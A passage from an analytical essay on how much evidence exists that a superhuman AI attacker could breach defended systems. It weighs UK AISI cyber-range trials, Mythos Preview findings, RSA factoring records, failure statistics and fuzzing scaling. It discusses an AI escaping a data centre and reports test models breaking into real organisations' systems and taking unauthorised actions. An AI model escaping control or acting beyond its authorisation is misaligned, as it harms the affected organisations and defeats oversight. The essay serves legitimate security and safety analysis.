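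Copies of an AI attacker help most with work that the target's owner can't see, such as searching a copy of the target's software for flaws. Once they start attacking the real target, they also create more chances to set off an alarm.

Stealth might matter even more to an AI than to a spy agency, because a company that catches its AI trying to escape can switch it off, while a state that gets caught can deny everything and try again. But an AI might not fear prison or retaliation, which restrain human attackers.

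### Do past false alarms show that AI is safe?

Choosing cases by their outcome can also make AI look too safe. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answered warnings about AI by comparing them to earlier fears about new technologies. LeCun mentioned Socrates, who thought writing would damage people's memories, and the belief that passengers couldn't breathe on a train travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. They implied that people usually exaggerate the risks of new technologies, so they are probably exaggerating the risks of AI.

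Critics point out that these examples are all technologies that turned out to be acceptably safe. Airships don't appear among them, because the people who thought they were too dangerous for passengers were right. Suppose people warned about 100 technologies. A list of the ones that turned out to be safe would consist entirely of false alarms whether 40 or 90 of the 100 had proved dangerous, so it can't show how often such warnings are wrong. A list of successful attacks has the reverse problem, because it leaves out the attacks that failed.

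Some alarms also look false only because people acted on them. Railways became safer partly because accidents and warnings led companies to install better brakes and signals.

A fair test would collect every serious warning about new technologies from some period, such as all those in one newspaper over a decade, before checking what happened. Even then, new technologies would be a very loose reference class for a superhuman attacker, since trains and printing presses don't search for ways around safety measures. Odlyzko's argument from the lack of digital catastrophes is better in one respect, because a real catastrophe would have been hard to leave out.

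The critics' objection removes one reason for thinking that AI is safe, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous. People who rely on famous hacks as evidence need to accept that the objection applies to their examples too.

### Evidence for each combination

We can combine the types of target and attacker to see where we have evidence. An AI trying to leave a well-defended data centre would belong mainly in the last row, with the resources of a state and perhaps better access, but we lack counts for that row. DOT&E wrote in its 2023 review that limited access to cloud companies' infrastructure had prevented the Pentagon from independently assessing how well commercial clouds would survive an attack.

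| Target | Criminals | Academics | Contests and bounties | Red teams | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary connected computers | Many break-ins, no count of attempts | Many published attacks, few published failures | 2 outright failures in 23 attempts with prepared exploits | 65% of 38,000 attacks in the 1990s; most outer defences held in 2023 | BUSBY's exploits, no count of attempts |
| Specialised systems not designed to resist attack | Thefts of keyless cars, no count of attempts | Demonstrations on chosen products | Contests for cars and industrial controls, with prepared exploits | Serious flaws in nearly all weapons tested from 2012 to 2017 | Stuxnet, no count of attempts |
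| Small systems designed to resist attack | No count | Timing attacks on seL4, outside its proofs | No count | No successful attack on the critical software of two rebuilt HACMS aircraft | No count |
| Well-defended systems that run outside code | No count | Rowhammer and Spectre, mostly in laboratories | Browsers at Pwn2Own; ten vulnerabilities in the FETT processors | Very little on commercial clouds | No count |

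## What do counted trials of AI attackers show?

Most of the gaps in that table exist because nobody recorded the failed attempts. People who test AI models can avoid this problem, because they can give a model the same task a dozen times, record every run and calculate a success rate. But the choice of targets can still distort the results, even if nobody hides a failure.

Some of the most careful tests come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated network it had built, and succeeded in every run they completed.

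### Zero Energy

AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. This one, Zero Energy, imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left attackers a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI left none in Zero Energy, so the models had to find a route that nobody had planned.

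Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators had a dedicated workstation for sensitive tasks, and computers signed or encrypted the traffic between them and ran software to detect attacks. Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. It had to obtain the hash of the main administrator's password for the research part. Storing only hashes usually protects passwords, but many Windows networks accept the hash itself as proof of identity, so whoever steals it can take control.

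AISI gave the models this goal and no other help.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

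Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is between 74 and 100 per cent. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they provide a sample of only one for estimating what share of well-built networks an AI could break into. Estimating that share would require tests on many different networks.

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The public can't use the models this way, but it was the right choice for measuring what an AI attacker could do, because such an attacker would hardly be held back by its own refusals.

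The other conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody was watching it or responding to alarms, and the computers lacked the newest security updates. AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, including Credential Guard, which makes login secrets harder to steal from a computer's memory. This may have helped the models, since their goal was to steal a login secret, but Credential Guard doesn't protect every place where Windows keeps one.

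AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The models could then reach the protected internal machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. Thesis9 reports that AISI considers this equivalent to starting with a foothold in the network, and that the next version will test attackers with and without one.

Because of the error, the trial didn't show whether either model could have got in from outside. But the error is also a good example for the proponents. Specialists spent five months securing a small network, had other experts review the design, and still left an unintended hole. Most real networks get less care. The foothold also matters less for an AI trying to leave a data centre, since it would start inside.

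Starting access made a difference in a test of 18 AI models by the consultancy Booz Allen. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that four models took full control of a network when they had a stolen employee login, and only one, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, did so without a login. The models' ranking also depended heavily on the software around each model, so a model that fails a trial may succeed with better tools.

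### From never to always

In April 2026, less than eight months before the Zero Energy announcement, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to finish one of AISI's company-network ranges. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the range, The Last Ones, as a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first.

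AISI had tested an early version of Claude Mythos. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version doubled the success rate on The Last Ones and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Progress wasn't limited to one company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to finish one of AISI's multi-step ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing all of The Last Ones.

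GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative of these models because it did very well on The Last Ones and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Better defences and the lack of a planted route stopped a model that could handle the easier network, but they did not stop the models OpenAI built next.

Scores may jump this suddenly because each attack is a long chain of steps. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps and has the same independent chance of succeeding at each. If that chance is 90 per cent, the model will finish about 3 per cent of its runs. At 99 per cent it will finish 72 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent, 97 per cent. Real models can go back and retry, so they don't follow this formula exactly. Still, a fairly small gain in reliability can take a model from rarely finishing a range to usually finishing it.

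The same arithmetic can help defenders, even if each defence is far from perfect. If they reduced the attacker's chance of success at each step from 99 to 90 per cent, its chance of completing every step would fall from 72 to 3 per cent.

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, the longest task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. Three months later it cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Newer models then exceeded even that projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

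The series of ranges also has a selection effect. AISI builds ranges to measure progress, so a network that no AI could ever break would be of little use. When models master one range, AISI builds a harder one. We should therefore expect models to break one range after another, even if some real systems would withstand every future model. The speed is harder to explain this way, because AISI expected Zero Energy to last and a model broke it the first time AISI used it.

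### How closely do the ranges resemble defended networks?

Zero Energy is closer to a real company's network than The Last Ones was, but the lack of defenders is a serious limitation. In the earlier range, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. A model that can try anything will probably do better than one that has to avoid notice. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that future tests include active defenders, because models may soon solve almost all the tests that use passive, vulnerable systems.

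GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to disconnect a machine or change the administrator's password. An inattentive team might not notice the attack, as the Pentagon's testers found in the 1990s.

The simulation was also harder to attack than a real network in some ways, because it had no employees to trick, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that most companies have. Real networks are usually larger, which gives an attacker more to search but also more chances to find a mistake. We can't tell from one simplified network which difference matters most. It seems safe to say only that the best current models can take over a small, carefully built Windows network if they start inside it and nobody defends it.

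That strongly supports the view that a superhuman attacker would breach most ordinary companies. It is much weaker evidence about a system like the rebuilt HACMS aircraft, whose designers had separated the risky software from the critical software.

### Mythos Preview and long-hardened software

The AI results that worried people most in 2026 came from announcements, which can leave out failed attempts. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

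In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that the announcement didn't make clear under what conditions the model had found the flaws or what people had contributed. The complaint is fair, and we also can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many searches found nothing.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, but reached a different conclusion about finding flaws. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which require a model to build a working exploit. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

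The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 well-known organisations recorded each month. The total was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free use of its models to Project Glasswing, so some of the increase may have come from people searching more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The start-up AISLE reported that some small models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw is easier than discovering it in a large program.

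The organisations that used Mythos Preview mostly praised it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, but said it had found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, said the newest models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. By the developers' count, one was real but minor, and the other four were not flaws. The developers thought there were few false alarms, even though these made up four of the five reports. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than earlier tools had.

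curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its developers had already run several AI tools on it. The poor haul could mean that curl has few flaws left. It could also mean that Mythos Preview overlooks the same flaws as those earlier tools, in which case a different kind of attacker might still find plenty.

AI has had less success with formally verified code. When Claude attacked lean-zip, the compression program with a computer-checked proof, both flaws it found were outside the verified part. Lean-zip is only one small program, but researchers who searched CompCert without AI also found flaws only in its unverified parts.

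### Tests built from known flaws

A test that counts every failure can still give a misleadingly high success rate if it includes only systems that somebody has already broken. One test in Epoch's review uses 405 smart contracts, small programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Attackers had exploited all of them between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability it was tested on, but the set included no contracts that had resisted attack.

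ExploitBench has a similar limitation. It gives models descriptions of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' scripts. The designers chose flaws that they knew, or strongly suspected, would let an attacker run code there. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. This shows that the model is extremely reliable at turning known flaws of this type into exploits, but not how often it would find a flaw in a program chosen at random.

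FrontierCyber, a test by the company Irregular, comes closer to what we want to know because it sets models loose on real software and hardware, where they may have to discover flaws for themselves. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

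Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either the numbers are noisy or the people who rated the challenges misjudged what is hard for an AI. So we can't tell from the table how close GPT-6 Astra is to solving an elite challenge. The zeros are still valuable, because press releases rarely include the targets a model failed to break.

GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores also shouldn't reassure anyone too much, because a model can fail more than 80 per cent of the time and still keep finding new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices while attempting these challenges. It never got through Zero Energy, though, which suggests that finding flaws and taking over a defended network are quite different skills.

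### The RSA records

Sometimes an AI gets a new result mainly by doing a familiar job faster. RSA, an encryption method that many websites use, depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes. From 2020 the public record for factoring numbers in the RSA challenge, a set published to test factoring methods, stood at 829 bits. In September 2026 the record was broken twice in 16 days. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu, using the AI agent Devin, reached 862 bits, and that Stephen Weis, using Claude, reached 896. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics processors that would otherwise have been idle.

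The best published method for numbers of this size is the number field sieve. The work it needs to factor a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as factoring an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number, the size of some old keys, would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number, and Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now factor one. But the 2,048-bit keys that websites commonly use would take tens of billions of times as much work as the new record. An AI that only ran the known method more efficiently would still be far from breaking them.

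The formula describes one method, so it doesn't limit what an AI could do with a better one. It does let us distinguish progress in skill and hardware, which will break keys just beyond the previous record, from the new mathematics needed to break keys with a large safety margin.

### What AI attackers do outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies are already using AI, and so far they seem to rely on old weaknesses. In November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agents search more thoroughly than people, work faster and cost little to run, so they can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years.

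The NCSC also said that these attacks are noisy and easy to detect. That may be true, but its figures would be less likely to include quieter attacks or ones that use new methods.

AI models have also broken into real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the systems of real organisations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. In a separate case, AISI's *Incident Report* found that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test.

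These incidents are important evidence about whether AI models stay within their instructions. They add little to what we know about well-defended targets, because most of the models broke into poorly defended ones.

### Has AI found a new attack class?

If the argument about superhuman attackers is right, AI will discover kinds of attack that people have missed. The public results include many new vulnerabilities but no clear example of a new kind of attack.

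| Result | Does it count failures? | What was new? |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Nothing, since AISI planted the route |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Techniques devised for that network |
| Mythos Preview at Mozilla | No | Vulnerabilities in known classes |
| Mythos Preview on curl | Only its false alarms | One minor vulnerability |
| FrontierCyber | Yes | Vulnerabilities in real products |
| lean-zip | Yes, in one program | A buffer overflow and a crash |
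| RSA records | No | Faster use of a known method |
| Attacks seen by the NCSC | No | Speed and scale |

Zero Energy is the most plausible exception. AISI credited the two Astra models with "original and experimental security research", which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and details of how operating systems and network protocols work. Zorz describes the models as devising new techniques.

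This matters because a model that can do research might eventually discover a new class. But a new technique can belong to an existing class. For example, the forged connections were a new use of an old method, since attackers have disguised the origin of network traffic for decades.

AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", OpenAI's highest rating for cyber capability. That rating doesn't require a new class either. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out a novel attack strategy against a hardened target, given only a broad goal. It can also qualify by building working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help, which is a much stronger claim about real targets than any AISI tested in Zero Energy.

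The lack of a new class of attack so far is weak evidence that AI can't find one, because people seldom find them either. Suppose human researchers discover a class as important as Rowhammer or Spectre about once every four years, the gap between those two. If AI found them at the same rate, there would be an 85 per cent chance of seeing none in the eight months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be 19 per cent. Several more years without one would be much stronger evidence, provided that companies publish what their models find. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet published the details of the weaknesses they announced on 5 December.

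## How far can past failures to break a system be extrapolated?

GPT-6 Astra failed at every elite challenge in FrontierCyber, and cryptographers have failed to break AES since 1998. Each failure is some evidence that the next attacker will fail too. With a few assumptions we can calculate how much, and the answer depends heavily on how hard the next attacker tries.

### What 1,000 failures rule out

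Suppose n attackers have tried to break a system and all of them failed. If each had the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of all n failing was (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would have produced this result less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers use the same rule to work out how common a side effect could be when none of their patients had it.

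If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, 1,000 failures imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that a single attempt has at most about a 0.3 per cent chance of success. After n failures, the chance that at least one of m further attempts succeeds could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(m/n) at the same confidence level.

| Further attempts after 1,000 failures | Upper limit on the chance of a break | Laplace's estimate |
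|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 91% |

The last column uses a formula from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats every value of p as equally likely before any attempts are made, and gives m/(n + m + 1) as the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts. This is a best guess. The middle column is an upper limit, and the true chance could be far below that limit.

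The limit depends only on the ratio of new effort to old effort, so we can count hours or years of work instead of attempts, as long as the new attacker achieves no more per hour than the old ones did. A record of failures is therefore reassuring only about attackers whose effort is small compared with what the system has already withstood. This is usually true of a criminal who tries for an afternoon. But if a thousand copies of an AI put in a combined 115 years of work, the system would need to have already survived about 11,500 years of comparable work for the limit to be as low as 3 per cent.

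Short trials rule out very little on this basis. After one team has spent six weeks failing to break a system, the upper limit on the chance that a second, equally good team would break it is 95 per cent.

### Systems that nobody can break

Laplace's formula always predicts a break eventually, because it gives no weight to p being exactly zero. But some systems, such as the one-time pad, are unbreakable within their stated claims. A better model would allow a system to be either unbreakable or breakable with some fixed chance per attempt.

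Suppose each attempt on a breakable system has a 0.3 per cent chance of success. Such a system then has about a 5 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), while an unbreakable one is certain to survive. Seeing 1,000 failed attempts therefore multiplies the odds that the system is unbreakable by about 20. Our conclusion also depends on our prior, the probability we gave to "unbreakable" before seeing the failures.

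| Prior that the system is unbreakable | After 1,000 failures | Chance that 1,000 more attempts break it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 51.5% | 46% |
| 0% | 0% | 95% |

Two people could agree on every fact about the 1,000 failures and still make forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. More failures would bring their forecasts closer together, unless one of them started out certain that the system could be broken, because no number of failures would change that person's mind. After 2,000 failures, someone who started out 5 per cent confident that the system is unbreakable should be about 95.5 per cent confident.

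Even this convergence depends on the assumed rate of 0.3 per cent. If breakable systems fall at only 0.003 per cent per attempt, 1,000 failures would raise a 50 per cent prior that a system is unbreakable to just 51 per cent. To the people attacking it, a system with one very obscure flaw looks almost exactly like a system with no flaws. This is a serious problem for using human failures to predict a superhuman attacker's chances, because such an attacker is supposed to be better at finding obscure flaws.

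We therefore need some other basis for the prior. Böhme argues for a low prior for large software systems, on the grounds that "for every net, there will always be a fish that slips through". One of his examples is Markup, an image tool that Google introduced with a version of Android in 2018. Nobody had thought to require that cropping a photograph delete the cropped part, so it stayed in the file, and someone who had cut a credit card number out of a picture might have shared it anyway. Researchers noticed the flaw in 2023.

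This is a good reason to expect flaws in an operating system or a browser. But Böhme's claim is about any "sufficiently large" system, so we could have a higher prior that a system is secure if it is small and its builders have proved a lot about it. For a new cipher, we can start from the competition counts, which suggest that about half of new public-key designs, or more, are breakable.

### Does everything break eventually?

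Some people deliberately set the prior probability that a cipher is unbreakable at zero. *Layering diverse cryptography to lower future secret attack risks* (Brown, 2021) does so when estimating how much safety people gain by encrypting data with several different ciphers at once, so that an attacker has to break all of them. In Brown's model, the chance that someone has found a break climbs towards 100 per cent as people spend more time looking, at a rate that differs from one cipher to the next.

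Bernstein objects that no observation could count against this model, because a broken cipher confirms it and an unbroken one can be explained by saying that people haven't spent enough time on it yet. He sees no obvious way to derive testable predictions from the model. Herley found the same fault in claims about "a sufficiently motivated attacker".

The assumption makes more sense as a precaution. Someone who has to keep medical records secret for 50 years loses little by assuming the worst about each cipher if adding a second one takes little extra work. Brown concludes that the extra layer is worthwhile for highly sensitive data. But we can't cite the assumption as evidence that a superhuman attacker would break AES.

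The model also does not distinguish between an attack existing and somebody finding it. For most purposes this hardly matters, since an attack that nobody finds does no harm. But it matters a great deal for a superhuman attacker, which might find attacks that people can't. Decades of failure by human cryptographers to break a system are good evidence that they will keep failing, but much weaker evidence that no attack exists.

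A model of how often ciphers are broken can be tested if it assumes they all share the same rate. Bernstein describes one that gives every design the same probability of breaking within a given number of months. In the AES competition, about a third of the designs broke within 12 months. At that rate, about 23 of the 69 post-quantum designs would be expected to break in their first year. By the end of the first round, which lasted a little over a year, 21 had broken, so the prediction was close, though it could easily have been wrong.

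Statisticians call an unbroken cipher a censored case, because they don't yet know when, or whether, it will fail. Patients who are still alive when a medical study ends are censored cases too. Standard methods can estimate from such data what share of cases survive to a given age, but not beyond the age of the oldest case without further assumptions. No modern cipher is 60 years old yet, so we can't determine from the data alone how many will last that long.

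Bernstein also discusses predicting failures from a design's features. He says public-key systems have a "terrible track record" when their designers advertised non-commutative mathematics (in which the order of operations changes the result) as a security improvement. A rule that predicts failure from this feature can also scare people away from secure designs, and he asks how far the phrase itself biases the reader. He suggests applying the rule to a set of designs, then checking some years later how many of those it approved have failed.

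### Shared blind spots

All the calculations so far assume that attempts are independent, but they rarely are. Attackers take the same courses, read the same papers and use the same tools, so if one of them overlooks a flaw, the others probably will too.

As an extreme example, suppose that the 1,000 attackers fall into 20 groups, and everyone in a group tries the same things. Their 1,000 failures then count as only 20. The upper limit on the chance of success per attempt rises from 0.3 per cent to 14 per cent, and an attacker who makes ten different attempts could have a 78 per cent chance of breaking the system, instead of 3 per cent.

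Rules and incentives can also steer researchers away from some kinds of attack. Bernstein suggests that NIST's rules may partly explain the lack of quantum attacks among the known breaks in its post-quantum contest. Entrants had to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, whose key takes about 2¹²⁸ operations to find on an ordinary computer or 2⁶⁴ on a quantum one. Researchers could break a design by beating either number. For almost all the designs, the best known attacks were much closer to beating the first number, so an ambitious researcher would spend their time on non-quantum attacks.

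Bernstein gives the example of a team that found a faster way to attack lattices and estimated that a quantum version would beat earlier quantum attacks at sizes people might use. The team then stressed that this didn't affect the designs' official security levels. It took years for anyone to publish a concrete analysis of the resources such a quantum attack would need. Bernstein also offers two other explanations for the lack of quantum breaks: quantum attacks matter for very few designs, or they are too hard to find. Under either explanation in which the attacks exist, hundreds of cryptographers could all have missed them.

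Shared blind spots make past failures less reassuring only if the next attacker doesn't have them. An AI that learned about security from human writing may have many of the same blind spots, which would make it more like a new member of one of the 20 groups than a 21st group. Consistent with this, AI models have so far mostly found flaws in familiar classes, though people built most of the tests and chose most of the targets.

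We could directly measure how much the flaws found by people and by an AI overlap. Suppose a program has 50 known flaws, either planted by researchers or discovered later. A human team finds 30 of them and an AI finds 20. If the two searches are independent, about 12 flaws should appear on both lists. An overlap of 19 would suggest that the AI mostly finds what people find, and an overlap of 3 would suggest that it looks in quite different places. In the second case, we could infer little about the AI's chances from years of human failure.

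### Estimating what nobody has found

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how often something new will turn up. Suppose that, of 20 successful attacks, eight used stolen passwords, six used memory corruption, four used command injection, one used a timing leak and one used a forged certificate. Two of these classes appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack belongs to a class not on the list is 2 in 20, or 10 per cent.

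This works because if we pick one of the 20 attacks at random and pretend it hasn't happened yet, there is a 2 in 20 chance that it is the timing leak or the forged certificate. Either would have looked new, since no other attack on the list is like it.

The method doesn't estimate how many classes remain. The 10 per cent could belong to one fairly common class that the investigators missed, or to a thousand extremely rare ones. The estimate is also reliable only if the 20 attacks are a fair sample. It will be too low if spies hide their most original attacks, and too high if researchers publish only the original ones.

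*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the method to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on a program that opens JPEG images, and treated each path through the program's code as a species. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or one in 142,000. At AFL's speed, that meant a new path about every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the wait had grown to about 15 minutes.

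AFL had found no crashes, and the estimate shows how unlikely the next input was to cause one. An input that causes a new kind of crash counts as a new species, so the chance of a crash can't be much higher than the chance of finding a new species, which was less than one in a million after a day.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable. After 12 hours, the method implied that AFL could eventually reach about 6,370. After a week, the estimate had fallen to 5,408, and AFL had already found 5,392 paths.

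Böhme points out that all these figures apply only to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. A biologist who fishes a lake with a coarse net can estimate how many species that net has yet to catch, but not how many are small enough to swim through it. Similarly, we can't use AFL's record to predict what a different fuzzer would find, let alone an AI that reads the code.

Even the same searcher can change as it learns. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them. Ten minutes into one search, it had executed 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. Böhme's extrapolation predicted 71.7 per cent after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. Most of his other predictions were accurate to within a percentage point or so, but nobody could have foreseen the jump from them.

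Böhme also cites advice from statisticians who study biodiversity to extrapolate no further than double the original sample. Under that advice, we could use a decade of attacks to predict roughly the next decade of similar attacks. A superhuman attacker might do far more than a decade's work in a month, and would also search differently from past attackers.

### The rising cost of the next flaw

Fuzzing also provides some of the best data on how quickly flaws become harder to find. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They concluded that a fuzzer with twice as many machines finds the same flaws in half the time, but that the number of machines has to grow exponentially for it to keep finding new ones at the same pace.

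In one thought experiment, Google's 25,000 fuzzing machines have stopped finding bugs, and 100 times as many machines then find five critical ones in a month. Once Google fixes those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to look for five more in a month, and might find fewer. On those figures, each bug takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the last.

Random testing finds new flaws more and more slowly because a few flaws are easy to trigger and a great many are very rarely triggered. Suppose random inputs trigger the easiest flaw once in 1,000 tries, the next once in 2,000, the next once in 4,000 and so on. Each doubling of the number of inputs then finds roughly one more flaw, so finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many inputs. If all the flaws were equally hard to trigger, or only one remained, this pattern would not hold, and adding machines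 to test more inputs would help much more.

This helps defenders who search first. They can remove the flaws that are easiest to find, and an attacker with the same method would then need a vastly bigger budget to find the next one. It is also a reason to doubt that more copies of the same attacker will keep finding breaks at the original rate.

The evidence is narrower than the headline result, though. Böhme and Falk recorded when each discovery happened and divided the times, so that eight hours on one machine stood in for one hour on eight, rather than running hundreds of machines side by side. That method almost guarantees the finding that old flaws are easy to rediscover, but not the finding about new flaws. However, the direct counts of vulnerabilities came from only 25 programs, all chosen because each had a known vulnerability. The rest of the data measured crashes or how much of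 the code the fuzzers reached. In one program, libxml2, the fuzzer unexpectedly sped up partway through.

Later work mostly fits diminishing returns but doesn't test the exponential law directly. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects on OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. Fuzzers found bugs at a high rate early on, largely because many bugs were already there when a project joined. The paper also cites a week-long experiment in which the amount of code reached grew with the logarithm of time, as the law would predict. But OSS-Fuzz tests programs as their developers change them, and new code brings new bugs, so there are always some that are easy to find.

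*Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated strategies for deciding when a project should get extra fuzzing. A middling strategy needed about 172 extra sessions for each vulnerability it found, and the most efficient needed 92. The strategy that often assigned the most sessions needed about 680, although it was slightly more likely than the middling one to find something each time it acted (2.78 per cent of the time instead of 2.32). Choosing where to search therefore changed the number of sessions needed per vulnerability more than sevenfold, with no change in the fuzzing itself.

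How much attention a program has already had matters even more. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) reports 4,908 bugs in 675 programs from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, after running two fuzzers for three days each on 30 processors. The researchers didn't do this for programs from OSS-Fuzz because they thought a few more days of fuzzing were highly unlikely to find anything new. An attacker who can choose neglected software can find the easy early bugs in one program after another.

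*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines can speed up a search by more than their number would suggest, and that this "might threaten" the law. The result weakens the claim that doubling the speed takes twice as many machines. It weakens the claim about new flaws much less, because if each flaw takes twice as many inputs as the last, making every machine twice as productive gains only one more flaw.

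### Attackers that reason

Böhme and Falk's law describes what happens when someone runs the same fuzzer for longer. Another specialist they shared the result with replied that a better method can find the same bug with orders of magnitude less work. Böhme and Falk agree that people should build smarter fuzzers instead of just adding machines.

Suppose a program runs a faulty piece of code only if its input begins with a particular eight-byte value. There are 2⁶⁴ such values, so a fuzzer that guesses blindly a million times a second would need about 585,000 years on average. An attacker who can read the program finds the value written there and triggers the faulty code on the first try. So a curve showing how much effort blind fuzzing takes can't predict how much effort an attacker who reads the program would need.

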